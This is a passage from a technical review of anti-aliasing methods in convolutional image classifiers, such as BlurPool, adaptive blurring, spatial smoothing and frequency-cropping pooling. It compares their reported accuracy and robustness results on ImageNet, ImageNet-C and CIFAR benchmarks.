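Accuracy rose in all 27 cases, though by only 0.03 points for AlexNet with the longest kernel. The five-weight blur adds 0.9 points to ResNet-50 without any new trainable weights, compared with 1.2 points from doubling the depth to ResNet-101. Zhang found the gains surprising, because a low-pass filter removes information, and suggests that the blur acts as a regulariser. His software page on PyPI, the index of Python packages, lists a slightly higher accuracy, 77.2%, for ResNet-50 with a four-weight kernel.

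On CIFAR-10, blurring sometimes lowered accuracy. A VGG network trained on randomly shifted images and tested on shifted images scored 93.8% without a blur, 93.6% with the three-weight kernel and 93.2% with the five-weight one. When the training images were not shifted, the five-weight blur raised accuracy on ordinary test images from 91.6% to 93.2%. Augmentation can evidently provide some of the same benefit as the blur.

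Zhang tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C as well. These are error rates in percent, averaged here over each group of corruptions, so lower is better.

| Test images | No blur | (1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 23.8 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.0 |
| Noise (3 types) | 71.3 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 66.9 |
| Blur (4 types) | 65.0 | 64.6 | 63.1 | 63.6 |
| Weather (4 types) | 54.1 | 54.2 | 53.2 | 52.5 |
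| Digital (4 types) | 54.5 | 53.3 | 52.7 | 51.8 |
| All 15 types | 60.6 | 59.5 | 58.4 | 58.1 |
| mCE | 76.4 | 75.2 | 73.7 | 73.4 |

With the five-weight kernel, the error rate fell by 4.4 points under noise and by 2.4 points across all corruptions, compared with 0.9 points on clean images. The blurred network was therefore more accurate on clean images and also lost less accuracy to corruption. It still misclassified two thirds of the noisy images. Errors also fell under pixelation and JPEG compression, by 4.4 and 3.5 points. They rose only under motion blur and elastic distortion, by less than 0.2 points each.

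The blur also made the network's predictions more stable on ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark of short clips in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. ResNet-50's predicted label changed between frames 7.9% of the time, and the five-weight kernel reduced this to 6.9%. The rate fell from 14.0% to 12.4% under Gaussian noise. It rose only on clips with changing brightness, from 3.0% to 3.2%.

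Zhang's unblurred networks were ready-made models, which weakens these comparisons because small differences in training could account for part of the gap. The retrained comparisons below suggest that such differences can have a large effect.

### Why noise should benefit more than blur

The folding arithmetic predicts that a blur layer helps with noise and does little for blurred photographs. A blur improves the ratio of image to noise only by keeping folded noise out. For a wave along one axis at a frequency ω below π/2, and a kernel with response H, white noise relative to the image is proportional to

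1 + H(π − ω)² / H(ω)²,

where the second term is the noise that folds down from π − ω. Without a blur the whole expression equals 2. With the (1, 2, 1)/4 kernel at 0.3π it is 1.07, so nearly all the folded noise has gone.

The blurring layer can't restore what a camera's blur removes from a photograph. If the camera's blur has response B(ω), the network receives H(ω) times the original wave from a sharp photograph and B(ω) · H(ω) times the wave from a blurred one, so the ratio between them is B(ω) whatever the kernel. A blurred photograph also has little fine detail left to fold into lower frequencies. The layer does little against fog and low contrast too, because they change mostly low frequencies, which it lets through.

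Training can still make the network more tolerant of blur, because a network that has learned to classify with less fine detail will lose less accuracy when that detail is absent. Yin and colleagues saw an extreme case on CIFAR-10, where a low-pass filter on the input raised accuracy under Gaussian blur by almost 17 points. This effect may explain the small gains on blurred photographs that surprised Zhang. It doesn't explain why errors under reduced contrast fell by 3.1 points, almost as much as under noise.

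### Filters predicted from the image

BlurPool applies the same kernel to every position and channel. Zou and colleagues argue that this is too crude, because one channel may hold sharp edges while another holds patches of colour. They illustrate the problem with an image that has impulse noise in the background and clean outlines in the foreground. A Gaussian blur strong enough to remove the noise also smears the outlines, but blurring the foreground less than the background preserves them.

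Their layer predicts a separate kernel for each position and for each of eight groups of channels. A small convolution computes each kernel's weights from the feature map, and a softmax makes them positive and sum to 1. The kernel can range from a plain average to no blur.

Zou and colleagues trained all versions of ResNet-101 with the same settings, so their comparison with BlurPool is fairer than one that uses ready-made models. The table gives percentages. The video frames come from ImageNet VID, a set of ordinary videos that the networks were not trained on.

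| Blur in ResNet-101 | Clean accuracy | Same label after a shift | Accuracy on video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7 | 90.6 | 67.6 |
| BlurPool, 3 × 3 | 78.4 | 91.6 | 68.8 |
| BlurPool, 5 × 5 | 77.7 | 91.8 | 67.0 |
| Predicted, 3 × 3 | 79.0 | 91.8 | 69.9 |
| Predicted, 5 × 5 | 78.6 | 92.2 | 69.1 |

The longer fixed kernel did not improve results on clean images and lowered them by 0.6 points on video frames. Predicted kernels did better than fixed ones at both sizes, by 0.6 and 0.9 points on clean images.

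Most of this benefit seems to come from adapting the blur to each position. In a ResNet-18 with small 112 × 112 inputs, accuracy was 66.5% without a blur, 66.7% with a fixed Gaussian, 67.7% with a kernel for each position, and 68.0% when channel groups also had separate kernels. One blur for all channels may be too crude, but separate kernels added only 0.3 points. Extra capacity could also contribute. Zou and colleagues report 67.7% for a widened network with 12.9 million parameters and 68.0% for their own with 12.6 million, both well above the ordinary network.

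Blurring improved segmentation on the COCO photographs, even though it might be expected to do the most harm there, because the network has to trace the outlines of objects. Fixed blurring raised the precision of object masks from 36.1 to 36.8, and predicted kernels raised it to 37.2.

Zou and colleagues report no ImageNet-C scores, and there is reason to doubt that their layer would handle noise as their illustration shows. According to the illustration, the layer should blur edges least. It instead learned to blur edges and foliage most, because they contain the highest frequencies, and its training on clean photographs did not teach it to distinguish edges from noise.

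### Blur that grows with depth

*Anti-aliasing Deep Image Classifiers using Novel Depth Adaptive Blurring and Activation Function* (Hossain, Teng and colleagues, 2021) varies the blur by layer instead. Hossain, Teng and colleagues found that deeper feature maps contain a larger share of high frequencies in three networks, and concluded that deeper layers need more blurring. Each downsampling step gets a 3 × 3 Gaussian kernel whose width σ is learned by the network and must increase with depth. In ResNet-101, the five widths start at 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5.

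Increasing σ in a kernel this small keeps strengthening the blur at middle frequencies, but not at the highest ones. At σ = 0.5, the weights along one axis are about (0.11, 0.79, 0.11), and the kernel lets through 57% of a wave at frequency π. At σ = 1, it lets through only 10%. At σ = 2.5, the kernel is almost a plain average of three values, and it lets through 30% of the wave with its sign reversed.

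They also replace the ReLU with an activation function that equals the input up to a learned threshold α, then levels off at 2α. The table shows their error rates for ResNet-101, in percent. Their test includes speckle noise and Gaussian blur as well as the usual 15 corruptions. The "spatially adaptive" layer appears to be the one by Zou and colleagues.

| Version | Clean | Noise (4 types) | Blur (5 types) | Weather (4 types) | Digital (4 types) | All 17 types |
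|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 22.6 | 72.3 | 64.6 | 53.0 | 53.5 | 61.1 |
| BlurPool, five weights | 22.6 | 67.8 | 63.1 | 51.1 | 50.9 | 58.5 |
| Spatially adaptive blur | 20.7 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 58.0 |
| Depth blur and new activation | 18.6 | 64.5 | 61.4 | 49.9 | 48.4 | 56.4 |

BlurPool reduced errors under noise by 4.5 points, as in Zhang's test, but did not reduce them on clean images. The spatially adaptive layer was nearly two points better on clean images but no better under noise, which fits the doubt about predicted filters.

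The full method has the lowest errors everywhere, but its advantage on corrupted images is mostly similar to that on clean ones. It reduced overall corruption error by 4.7 points and clean error by 4.1. Noise and the digital corruptions were the only types where error fell by more than it did on clean images.

There are also reasons for caution about the size of the gain on clean images. When Hossain and colleagues tested the parts separately, the ordinary network scored 76.37%, the depth blur with an ordinary ReLU 79.95%, the new activation without the blur 76.90%, and both together 81.45%. The blur alone therefore added 3.6 points, several times what other groups found for ResNets of this depth. The main results, however, list the ordinary network's clean accuracy as 77.37%. All three of its shift scores also differ by exactly one point between the two tables, which looks like an error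 in one of them. The higher clean accuracy matches that of Zhang's ready-made ResNet-101 to the second decimal.

Their test of kernel size shows more clearly that too much blurring can reduce clean accuracy. With an ordinary ReLU, accuracy fell from 79.95% with a 3 × 3 kernel to 78.85% with 5 × 5 and 77.03% with 7 × 7. They note that a 7 × 7 kernel is half as wide as the 14 × 14 maps it acts on in the deepest downsampling step. *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets* (2022) also warns that a blur large enough to remove nearly all sensitivity to shifts would significantly reduce accuracy.

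### Where to put the blur

Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues (2020) made the most careful comparison in *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks*. They trained an unblurred ResNet-50 with the official public code of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, then added fixed blurs at one place after another.

BlurPool blurs after the ReLU. Vasconcelos and colleagues instead blur and subsample straight after the convolution, then apply the ReLU to the smaller map. The ReLU still creates high frequencies, but they cause no aliasing until the next downsampling step, and the layers in between can use them. They argued in 2021 that BlurPool discards these frequencies too early.

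They also leave the blur out of the first layer, because that layer's 7 × 7 filters could learn to blur. Their results on clean images support this choice. A three-weight blur after the skip-connection filters raised accuracy from 76.5% to 77.2%, while the same blur after the first convolution lowered it to 76.1%.

Blurring after every convolution, including those that do not downsample, lowered accuracy to 73.9%. Blurring both before and after every convolution, with seven-weight kernels, lowered it to 61.5%. In layers that do not downsample, a blur mostly discards detail without preventing any aliasing.

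Blurring also widens the network's view of the image, since every blur draws in more neighbouring values, but this alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. To test it, they blurred and subsampled before the main convolution, so that its filters covered a much larger area. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 points in the residual blocks, compared with 0.4 for the normal arrangement, and fell by 1.6 points at the max pooling.

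The next table shows how the same placements performed on ImageNet-C. Clean accuracy is in percent, and the noise columns give the corruption error. "Block convolutions" are the strided convolutions on the main path of the residual blocks.

| Blur added to | Clean accuracy | mCE | Gaussian noise | Shot noise | Impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5 | 71.4 | 69 | 71 | 71 |
| Skip connections | 77.1 | 70.9 | 68 | 70 | 70 |
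| Max pooling | 76.6 | 72.0 | 70 | 72 | 73 |
| Block convolutions | 76.8 | 71.6 | 70 | 72 | 72 |
| Skip connections and max pooling | 77.1 | 71.2 | 70 | 71 | 73 |
| Skip connections and block convolutions | 77.5 | 70.9 | 69 | 71 | 72 |
| All three | 77.5 | 70.0 | 68 | 70 | 70 |

Blurring at all three places gave the best result, but it reduced the error by only one point for each type of noise. Blurring the skip connections alone did equally well under noise, and every other placement left the noise errors unchanged or raised them. Because each row comes from one trained network, differences this small may be due to chance. The max-pooling row is especially surprising because average pooling in the stem gave most of the protection in the 2025 experiments. The results may differ because those experiments removed the max operation, while this network keeps it and blurs its output.

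The overall improvement on corrupted images is also hardly larger than the improvement on clean ones. By Zhang's figures for ResNet-50, one point of mCE corresponds to about 0.8 points of ordinary error, so the fall of 1.4 in mCE is about 1.1 points of ordinary error, while clean error fell by 1.0.

In Vasconcelos and colleagues' 2021 paper, blurring lowered their own network's mCE from 71.4 to 70.0. The paper's main comparison shows a much larger gain because it sets the blurred network against the published ResNet-50, which scored 76.7. The unblurred network also beat BlurPool's 73.4, mainly through lower errors on noise and fog, though its clean accuracy was slightly lower. Differences in training code or image preparation can evidently affect ImageNet-C scores more than adding a blur does.

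This is the main reason to be cautious about Zhang's larger gain under noise. Hossain and colleagues found a similar gain, but their unblurred network may also have been ready-made. BlurPool also uses longer kernels and blurs after the ReLU, so the designs may still differ in how much they help. Settling the question would require training BlurPool and an unblurred network several times with the same code and testing both on noise.

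### Results by type of corruption

The table compares the blur with two ways of changing the training images, using the corruption errors that Vasconcelos and colleagues report for ResNet-50. RandAugment applies randomly chosen transformations to each training photograph. Vasconcelos and colleagues left out its contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness changes, which overlap with the test corruptions. ANT, a method by Rusak and colleagues, trains a second network to generate noise that causes the classifier to make mistakes. In the table, "blur" means blurring at all three placements. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

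| Corruption | No blur, 90 epochs | Blur, 90 epochs | No blur, 180 epochs | RandAugment, 180 epochs | RandAugment and blur, 180 epochs | ANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 69 | 68 | 70 | 60 | 59 | 39 |
| Shot noise | 71 | 70 | 72 | 58 | 58 | 40 |
| Impulse noise | 71 | 70 | 72 | 60 | 61 | 39 |
| Defocus blur | 73 | 72 | 71 | 70 | 70 | 68 |
| Glass blur | 88 | 85 | 87 | 90 | 84 | 78 |
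| Motion blur | 80 | 82 | 79 | 76 | 75 | 73 |
| Zoom blur | 78 | 75 | 76 | 80 | 76 | 77 |
| Snow | 73 | 72 | 73 | 70 | 69 | 71 |
| Frost | 69 | 62 | 69 | 67 | 65 | 66 |
| Fog | 50 | 50 | 51 | 44 | 41 | 68 |
| Brightness | 54 | 52 | 53 | 50 | 48 | 55 |
| Contrast | 66 | 66 | 66 | 57 | 55 | 69 |
| Elastic distortion | 82 | 81 | 81 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Pixelation | 80 | 81 | 81 | 86 | 82 | 63 |
| JPEG compression | 67 | 66 | 67 | 64 | 61 | 64 |
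| mCE | 71.4 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 67.4 | 65.5 | 63.0 |
| Clean error (%) | 23.5 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 22.8 | 21.6 | 23.9 |

Vasconcelos and colleagues say that in the 90-epoch results, errors fell on every corruption except pixelation and blur. But relative to their own unblurred network, errors rose for motion blur and pixelation, stayed the same for fog and contrast, and fell for everything else, including the other three kinds of blur. Frost alone accounts for about a third of the total improvement. The frost score of 62 is also well below the 67 to 69 of the partly blurred networks, so it may not be typical.

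The theory predicts little benefit for blurred photographs, but it also predicts a larger benefit for noise than the one point found here. The effect on pixelated images is harder to predict, because pixelation removes fine detail and adds sharp edges between blocks. Errors on pixelated images fell by 4.4 points in Zhang's results and by 10.1 points with Hossain and colleagues' full method.

### Compared with changing the training images

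Changing the training images reduces errors under noise far more than adding a blur. RandAugment lowered the three noise scores by 10 to 14 points in the 180-epoch networks, although none of its transformations adds noise. ANT's noise scores are more than 40 points below those of the published ResNet-50, with the same clean error. Yin and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise raised ResNet-50's accuracy under Gaussian noise by about 25 points but lowered it under fog and contrast corruptions.

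Adding the blur to RandAugment lowered mCE on ImageNet-C by a further 1.9 points and clean error by 1.2, but the average over the three noise types didn't change. The improvement in mCE came from other corruptions, such as glass blur, zoom blur, pixelation and fog.

Replacing the ReLU with Swish, a smooth activation function that creates weaker high frequencies, gave the combined network an mCE of 64.9 and a clean error of 21.2%. That network beat ANT on nine of the 15 corruptions and on clean images, but ANT had the lower mCE because it led by about 20 points on each kind of noise. If sensor grain is the main concern, the results for the noise corruptions are more useful than the average.

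Augmentation also changed how much the blur helped on clean images. In the 2021 experiments, the blur raised ResNet-50's accuracy after 180 epochs from 77.4% to 77.8% without RandAugment, and from 77.3% to 78.5% with it. Without RandAugment, the blur helped more after 90 epochs, adding 1.0 points.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these four 180-epoch networks on images with one sixteenth of the spectrum removed at a time. The blurred network was more accurate than the ordinary one whichever band was missing. RandAugment alone helped only when the lowest frequencies were missing, but combining it with the blur helped for every band. They conclude that the blur extends the benefits of augmentation across the spectrum. But a network that stays accurate without a band may still lose accuracy when that band is noisy, and this seems to be the case here, since the noise scores did not change.

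### Other networks and the computational cost

The benefit seems to be smaller in networks that have no strided 1 × 1 skip connections. A three-weight blur raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B0, a compact network, on clean ImageNet only from 76.40% to 76.65%, and from 76.98% to 77.17% with RandAugment. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the small gain to the network's downsampling layers, which already have 3 × 3 filters. They report no ImageNet-C results for EfficientNet-B0.

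A blur can't recover everything that downsampling loses. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on learning from a few examples, using 84 × 84 images. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 75.3% with the usual strided first layer and 77.0% with a three-weight blur before it. Removing the stride raised accuracy to 77.9%, but the following layers then had four times as many positions to process.

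How much blurring slows a network depends on the design. Even Zhang's longest fixed blur, with seven weights, added only 12.3% to the running time of his CIFAR-10 network. Predicting kernels adds more. Zou and colleagues' ResNet-101 takes 6.4 milliseconds per image instead of 4.3, and has about 4% more parameters. Hossain and colleagues report that their network takes 22.6 minutes per training epoch, compared with 16.3 for the ordinary ResNet-101, but needs about 95 epochs instead of 110, so total training time rises by about a fifth.

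All these corruption scores come from ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, in work from 2019 to 2021, and the 2025 pooling experiments also used ResNets. These results don't show whether blurring would still help a newer convolutional network trained for a long time with heavy augmentation. The gains were smaller for EfficientNet-B0 and for longer training without augmentation, which is some reason to expect a smaller benefit.

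The final table gives changes in clean accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the unblurred network in the same study. A negative change in corruption error is an improvement. The corruption-error figures for Hossain and colleagues are changes in the plain average error over 17 corruptions, and the others are changes in mCE.

| Study | Model and change | Clean accuracy | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
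| Zhang | ResNet-50, three-weight BlurPool | +0.7 | −2.7 |
| Zhang | ResNet-50, five-weight BlurPool | +0.9 | −3.0 |
| Zou and colleagues | ResNet-101, 3 × 3 BlurPool | +0.7 | Not reported |
| Zou and colleagues | ResNet-101, predicted 3 × 3 kernels | +1.3 | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues | ResNet-101, five-weight BlurPool | +0.0 | −2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | ResNet-101, depth blur and new activation | +4.1 | −4.7 |
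| Vasconcelos and colleagues | ResNet-50, blur on skip connections | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | ResNet-50, blur at three places | +1.0 | −1.4 |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | ResNet-50, RandAugment without blur | −0.2 | −3.8 |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | ResNet-50, RandAugment and blur | +1.0 | −5.7 |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | EfficientNet-B0, three-weight blur | +0.3 | Not reported |

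## Does the gain come from less aliasing or from averaging?

Most networks with added blur became slightly more accurate on clean photographs, even though blurring discards information. The usual explanation is that the blur reduces aliasing in the input to later layers. Park and Kim argue instead that neighbouring values in a feature map behave like an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, and that averaging these values makes the network more stable.

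The aliasing and averaging explanations overlap a good deal. About nine tenths of the white-noise variance that a 2 × 2 average removes before downsampling would otherwise have aliased into lower frequencies. Telling the two explanations apart therefore requires cases where they predict different results.

### Neighbouring features as an ensemble

Park and Kim's layer, spatial smoothing, sits at the end of each stage of a network. It bounds every value z in the feature map and then averages 2 × 2 neighbours:

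Smooth(z) = Blur(ReLU(τ · tanh(z/τ))).

The tanh function ranges from −1 to 1, so the result stays between −τ and τ. With the usual setting of τ = 10, a value of 1 hardly changes, 10 becomes 7.6 and 30 becomes 9.95. The layer has no trainable weights.

The bound matters because Park and Kim treat each value as an answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is an edge at this position. Values at neighbouring positions are computed from nearly the same patch of the image, so they resemble the answers of several models given the same patch. Averaging N independent answers divides their variance by N.

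They derive a smoother training loss from this. A network that gives the correct class a probability p has a loss of −log p on that image, the negative log-likelihood. If p̄ averages N independent predictions with mean μ and variance σ², a first-order expansion gives

Var[−log p̄] ≈ σ² / (Nμ²).

A loss that fluctuates less has a flatter surface, which makes training easier. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with dropout, smoothing reduced the curvature of the loss and lowered the training loss from 0.0220 to 0.0194. The lower training loss counts against Zhang's suggestion that the blur acts as a regulariser, since regularisers usually raise it.

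The derivation has two weak points. Neighbouring values are rarely independent, so averaging them can remove much less variance than the formula implies. The formula also describes random variation between runs, which comes from dropout, while an ordinary network always gives the same output for a given image. Park and Kim reply that an ordinary network's feature maps still vary from position to position, but some of that variation comes from the image itself.

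### Results with spatial smoothing

The table gives Park and Kim's accuracies on clean images, in percent. The dropout networks keep dropout on at test time and average the predictions of 50 runs. ResNeXt is a ResNet with parallel branches in each block.

| Network and images | Ordinary | Ordinary, smoothed | Dropout | Dropout, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 70.3 | 70.6 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
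| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.0 | 76.9 | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| ResNeXt-50, ImageNet | 77.7 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 78.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.9 | 78.9 | 77.3 | 78.9 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 79.9 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 80.1 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 71.6 | 72.2 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 67.6 | 71.7 | 67.3 | 70.4 |

The gain on ResNet-50 matches what Zhang found for BlurPool. Smoothing helped the dropout networks more in every row but the last, as the ensemble view predicts, though on ImageNet the difference is tiny for the two deeper networks. The CIFAR-100 gain calls for some caution because the ordinary ResNet-18 scored 77.9% in this comparison and 77.1% in another of Park and Kim's tables, a difference nearly as large as the gain itself.

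An ensemble should also improve calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Negative log-likelihood fell in nine of the ten ordinary networks tested, but calibration error rose in six of them, including ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

On CIFAR-100-C, smoothing lowered the mean corruption error of ResNet-18 with dropout at every ensemble size, though the smoothed network's higher clean accuracy may explain part of the drop.

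Smoothing also raised the band-noise curve of ResNet-50 on ImageNet at high frequencies. The network is weakest against a wave at 0.3π. By the end of the first stage that wave has moved to 0.8π, where a 2 × 2 average keeps only 31% of its amplitude. The average therefore removes most of the wave and leaves less of it to alias again when the resolution is next halved, so averaging and reduced aliasing both predict this improvement.

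The smoothing layer slowed ImageNet training with dropout modestly, from 755 to 675 images a second, or about 11%. Two smoothed runs matched the negative log-likelihood of 50 unsmoothed ones, so for anyone already using dropout ensembles, the layer saves far more time than it adds.

### More averaging is not always better

If lower variance were the only benefit, a wider blur should help more. Park and Kim tested this on CIFAR-100 with dropout. They kept the bounded activation in every test. The table gives accuracies in percent.

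| Network | No blur | (1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 69.8 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 72.0 |
| VGG-19 | 69.8 | 70.4 | 71.9 | 71.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 77.6 | 78.9 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 79.9 | 79.4 |

The widest kernel removes the most variance, but it never performed best, and on ResNet-50 the gain disappeared entirely. Reduced aliasing explains the results a little better than averaging does, because the three-weight kernel already removes nearly all the folded noise and a wider one mostly discards detail. However, the two-weight kernel did best on the two ResNets, even though it leaves more folded noise than the others.

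They also tested the parts of the layer separately, again with dropout on CIFAR-100. One version replaced the tanh with division by 5.

| Network | Neither part | Bounded activation | Division by 5 | Blur | Blur and bounded activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 68.8 | 70.4 | 72.5 | 72.4 | 72.7 |
| VGG-19 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 72.5 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 78.6 | 78.9 |
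| ResNet-50 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 80.1 |

In the ResNets, the blur provides nearly all the improvement. In VGG-19, however, division by a constant beat the full smoothing layer, even though it averages nothing and removes no frequency. It doesn't bound values either, although Park and Kim list it among the functions that do. Much of the VGG gain must therefore come from something else, probably smaller activations that make these networks easier to train.

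VGG-19 also has an unusually weak starting point, because it ends in fully connected layers where a ResNet has global average pooling. Replacing those layers with global average pooling raised its accuracy with dropout from 67.3% to 71.9%, a larger gain than smoothing gave. Park and Kim count this as support for the averaging explanation, since global average pooling is an extreme form of smoothing. But reducing a map to its mean keeps only the zero frequency, without aliasing other frequencies into it, so the aliasing explanation predicts the same result. The four-point gain from smoothing VGG-19, though the most impressive in their tables, is probably the least informative.

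### Blurring before the activation

Park and Kim's main argument against the aliasing view comes from pre-activation networks. An ordinary network applies batch normalisation and a ReLU after each convolution, so the values that reach a blur are never negative. A pre-activation network applies them before the convolution, so the raw outputs at the end of each stage can be positive or negative.

In a pre-activation VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, blurring alone raised the negative log-likelihood, which means worse predictions. Adding a bounded activation before the blur lowered it to below that of the unblurred network. The same pattern appeared in VGG-19, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and with BlurPool. The paper concludes that blur layers in earlier work owed their gains to the ReLU that happened to come before them, not to less aliasing.

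The test shows that reducing aliasing isn't enough to make a blur worthwhile. The kernel weakens high frequencies by the same factor in both types of network, but it helped one and harmed the other.

Blurring before a ReLU can destroy information that blurring after it would preserve. Suppose a filter that detects fine stripes outputs +1, −1, +1, −1. A two-value average turns this into zeros, and a later ReLU can't recover the stripes. If the ReLU comes first, it outputs 1, 0, 1, 0, which averages to 0.5 everywhere, so later layers can still detect that stripes are present. If a network does better with the blur after the ReLU, this difference could be the reason, with no need for ensembles or aliasing. Such a result therefore doesn't show that the ensemble explanation is right.

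The harm from blurring a pre-activation VGG's raw outputs is also hard to explain by the idea that a blur must act on something like probabilities. Except near the edges, a fixed blur and a convolution without a stride give the same result in either order. Blurring the raw outputs is therefore equivalent to blurring the non-negative activations that entered the last convolution, which are suitable values to average under that idea. The blur's placement does change whether a ReLU acts on the convolution's output first.

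The reversal is also open to doubt, because the added activation raised accuracy by 1.6 points in the ordinary VGG-16 without any blur. And blurring early is not always harmful, since Vasconcelos and colleagues blur straight after the convolution, before the ReLU, and still measured small gains in ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

### Cropping the spectrum

If the gain comes from less aliasing, a layer that removes aliasing exactly should do at least as well as a blur. Zhendong Zhang (not the Zhang of BlurPool) built such a layer in *Frequency Pooling* (2021), and Grabinski, Jung and colleagues used nearly the same construction in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022). To shrink a 56 × 56 map to 28 × 28, the layer computes the map's Fourier transform, keeps the 28 × 28 block of lowest frequencies and transforms that block back. The layer is therefore an ideal low-pass filter with its cut-off at π/2.

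Zhendong Zhang proves that no other alias-free method preserves the map better than cropping. The squared error of a reconstruction is the error in the low frequencies plus the energy of the missing high frequencies. Cropping makes the first part zero, and no alias-free method can reduce the second. BlurPool weakens some low frequencies and still lets a little noise alias, while cropping does neither.

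The table compares the layers in networks with ordinary training, with accuracies in percent. The first six rows come from Zhendong Zhang, who averaged three runs on CIFAR-100 and also used 200 ImageNet categories with 500 training images each. The last row comes from Grabinski and colleagues. DenseNet is a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones.

| Network and images | Usual downsampling | BlurPool | Cropping |
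|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-41, CIFAR-100 | 74.90 | 75.55 | 75.45 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.52 | 77.43 | 77.36 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 76.56 | 76.95 | 77.68 |
| DenseNet-121, 200 categories | 77.47 | 77.14 | 77.56 |
| ResNet-50, 200 categories | 74.44 | 76.12 | 76.05 |
| MobileNetV2, 200 categories | 73.01 | 74.03 | 74.72 |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.78 | 95.04 | 94.66 |

Zhendong Zhang also trained the three CIFAR-100 networks without shifting the training images, and BlurPool was about half a point more accurate on each. Over all ten comparisons, BlurPool was more accurate in seven and cropping in three, never by more than 0.75 points. Removing aliasing exactly therefore did not beat blurring overall on clean images.

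This is weaker evidence against the aliasing view than it seems. BlurPool's three-weight kernel already keeps out nearly all the folded noise, so an exact method has little left to remove, and later layers can amplify whatever the blur has weakened. The aliasing view therefore predicts roughly a tie.

In the pre-activation ResNet-18, predictions stayed the same under a shift 86.5% of the time with the usual downsampling, 86.2% with BlurPool and 94.5% with cropping. The network with cropping was also the least accurate, though only by a few tenths of a point. Removing the last of the aliasing clearly makes a network more stable under shifts, but it doesn't seem to improve clean accuracy.

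BlurPool did no harm in the same row, which suggests that the harm in Park and Kim's pre-activation test is not general. This doesn't refute their result, because the row gives accuracy on an easier dataset, not negative log-likelihood.

Cropping also lets us test extra averaging with no aliasing. Zhendong Zhang kept only the lowest 37.5% of frequencies along each axis instead of 50%, which cuts the variance of white noise from 0.25σ² to 0.14σ². Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 0.2 to 1.3 points in all three networks. Keeping 25% lowered it by more than 11 points. Further low-pass filtering of this kind therefore only loses detail once aliasing is gone.

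A network can also prevent aliasing without blurring. *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets* pairs filters whose responses, a and b, are a quarter of a cycle apart, and combines them as √(a² + b²). For a pure wave, the two responses are a cosine and a sine, whose squares add up to a constant, so no high frequency remains to alias. In AlexNet and ResNet models on ImageNet, replacing the blur with this operation in the channels with stripe-like filters gave higher accuracy at the same stability under shifts. This fits the idea that a blur helps despite the information it removes.

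### Removing the ringing as well

A sharp cut in the spectrum has a side effect, which is that ripples appear beside edges in the smaller map. This ringing is the subject of *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, which adds one step to FrequencyLowCut pooling. Before cropping, the new layer, ASAP, multiplies the spectrum by a Hamming window, a curve that falls smoothly from the centre outwards. (It also corrects a small drift from repeated Fourier transforms.) In terms of frequency, the published formula for the window comes to

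H(ω) = 0.54 + 0.46 cos ω.

This is exactly the response of a three-weight blur with kernel (0.23, 0.54, 0.23). ASAP therefore applies almost the same blur as BlurPool, whose kernel is (1, 2, 1)/4, followed by an exact crop. The response still drops from 0.54 to zero at π/2, so the window should reduce ringing but not quite eliminate it.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of networks trained without adversarial training, first on clean images and then on corrupted ones. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over five training runs, and the ImageNet figures come from one run.

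| Network and images | Usual downsampling | FrequencyLowCut | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.0 → 76.9 | 93.1 → 78.6 | 93.1 → 78.7 |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.9 → 75.7 | 92.9 → 78.3 | 93.2 → 78.9 |
| Wide ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.3 → 77.1 | 94.3 → 79.3 | 94.5 → 79.9 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 94.7 → 71.3 | 94.3 → 71.4 | 94.5 → 71.6 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.6 → 34.4 | 69.2 → 40.2 | 69.5 → 40.3 |
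| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.9 → 40.8 | 77.1 → 50.5 | 77.1 → 50.8 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 77.3 → 46.1 | 78.2 → 52.9 | 78.1 → 53.1 |
| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 78.3 → 45.2 | 79.7 → 48.5 | 79.7 → 49.0 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 71.4 → 34.1 | 66.8 → 34.7 | 66.8 → 35.1 |

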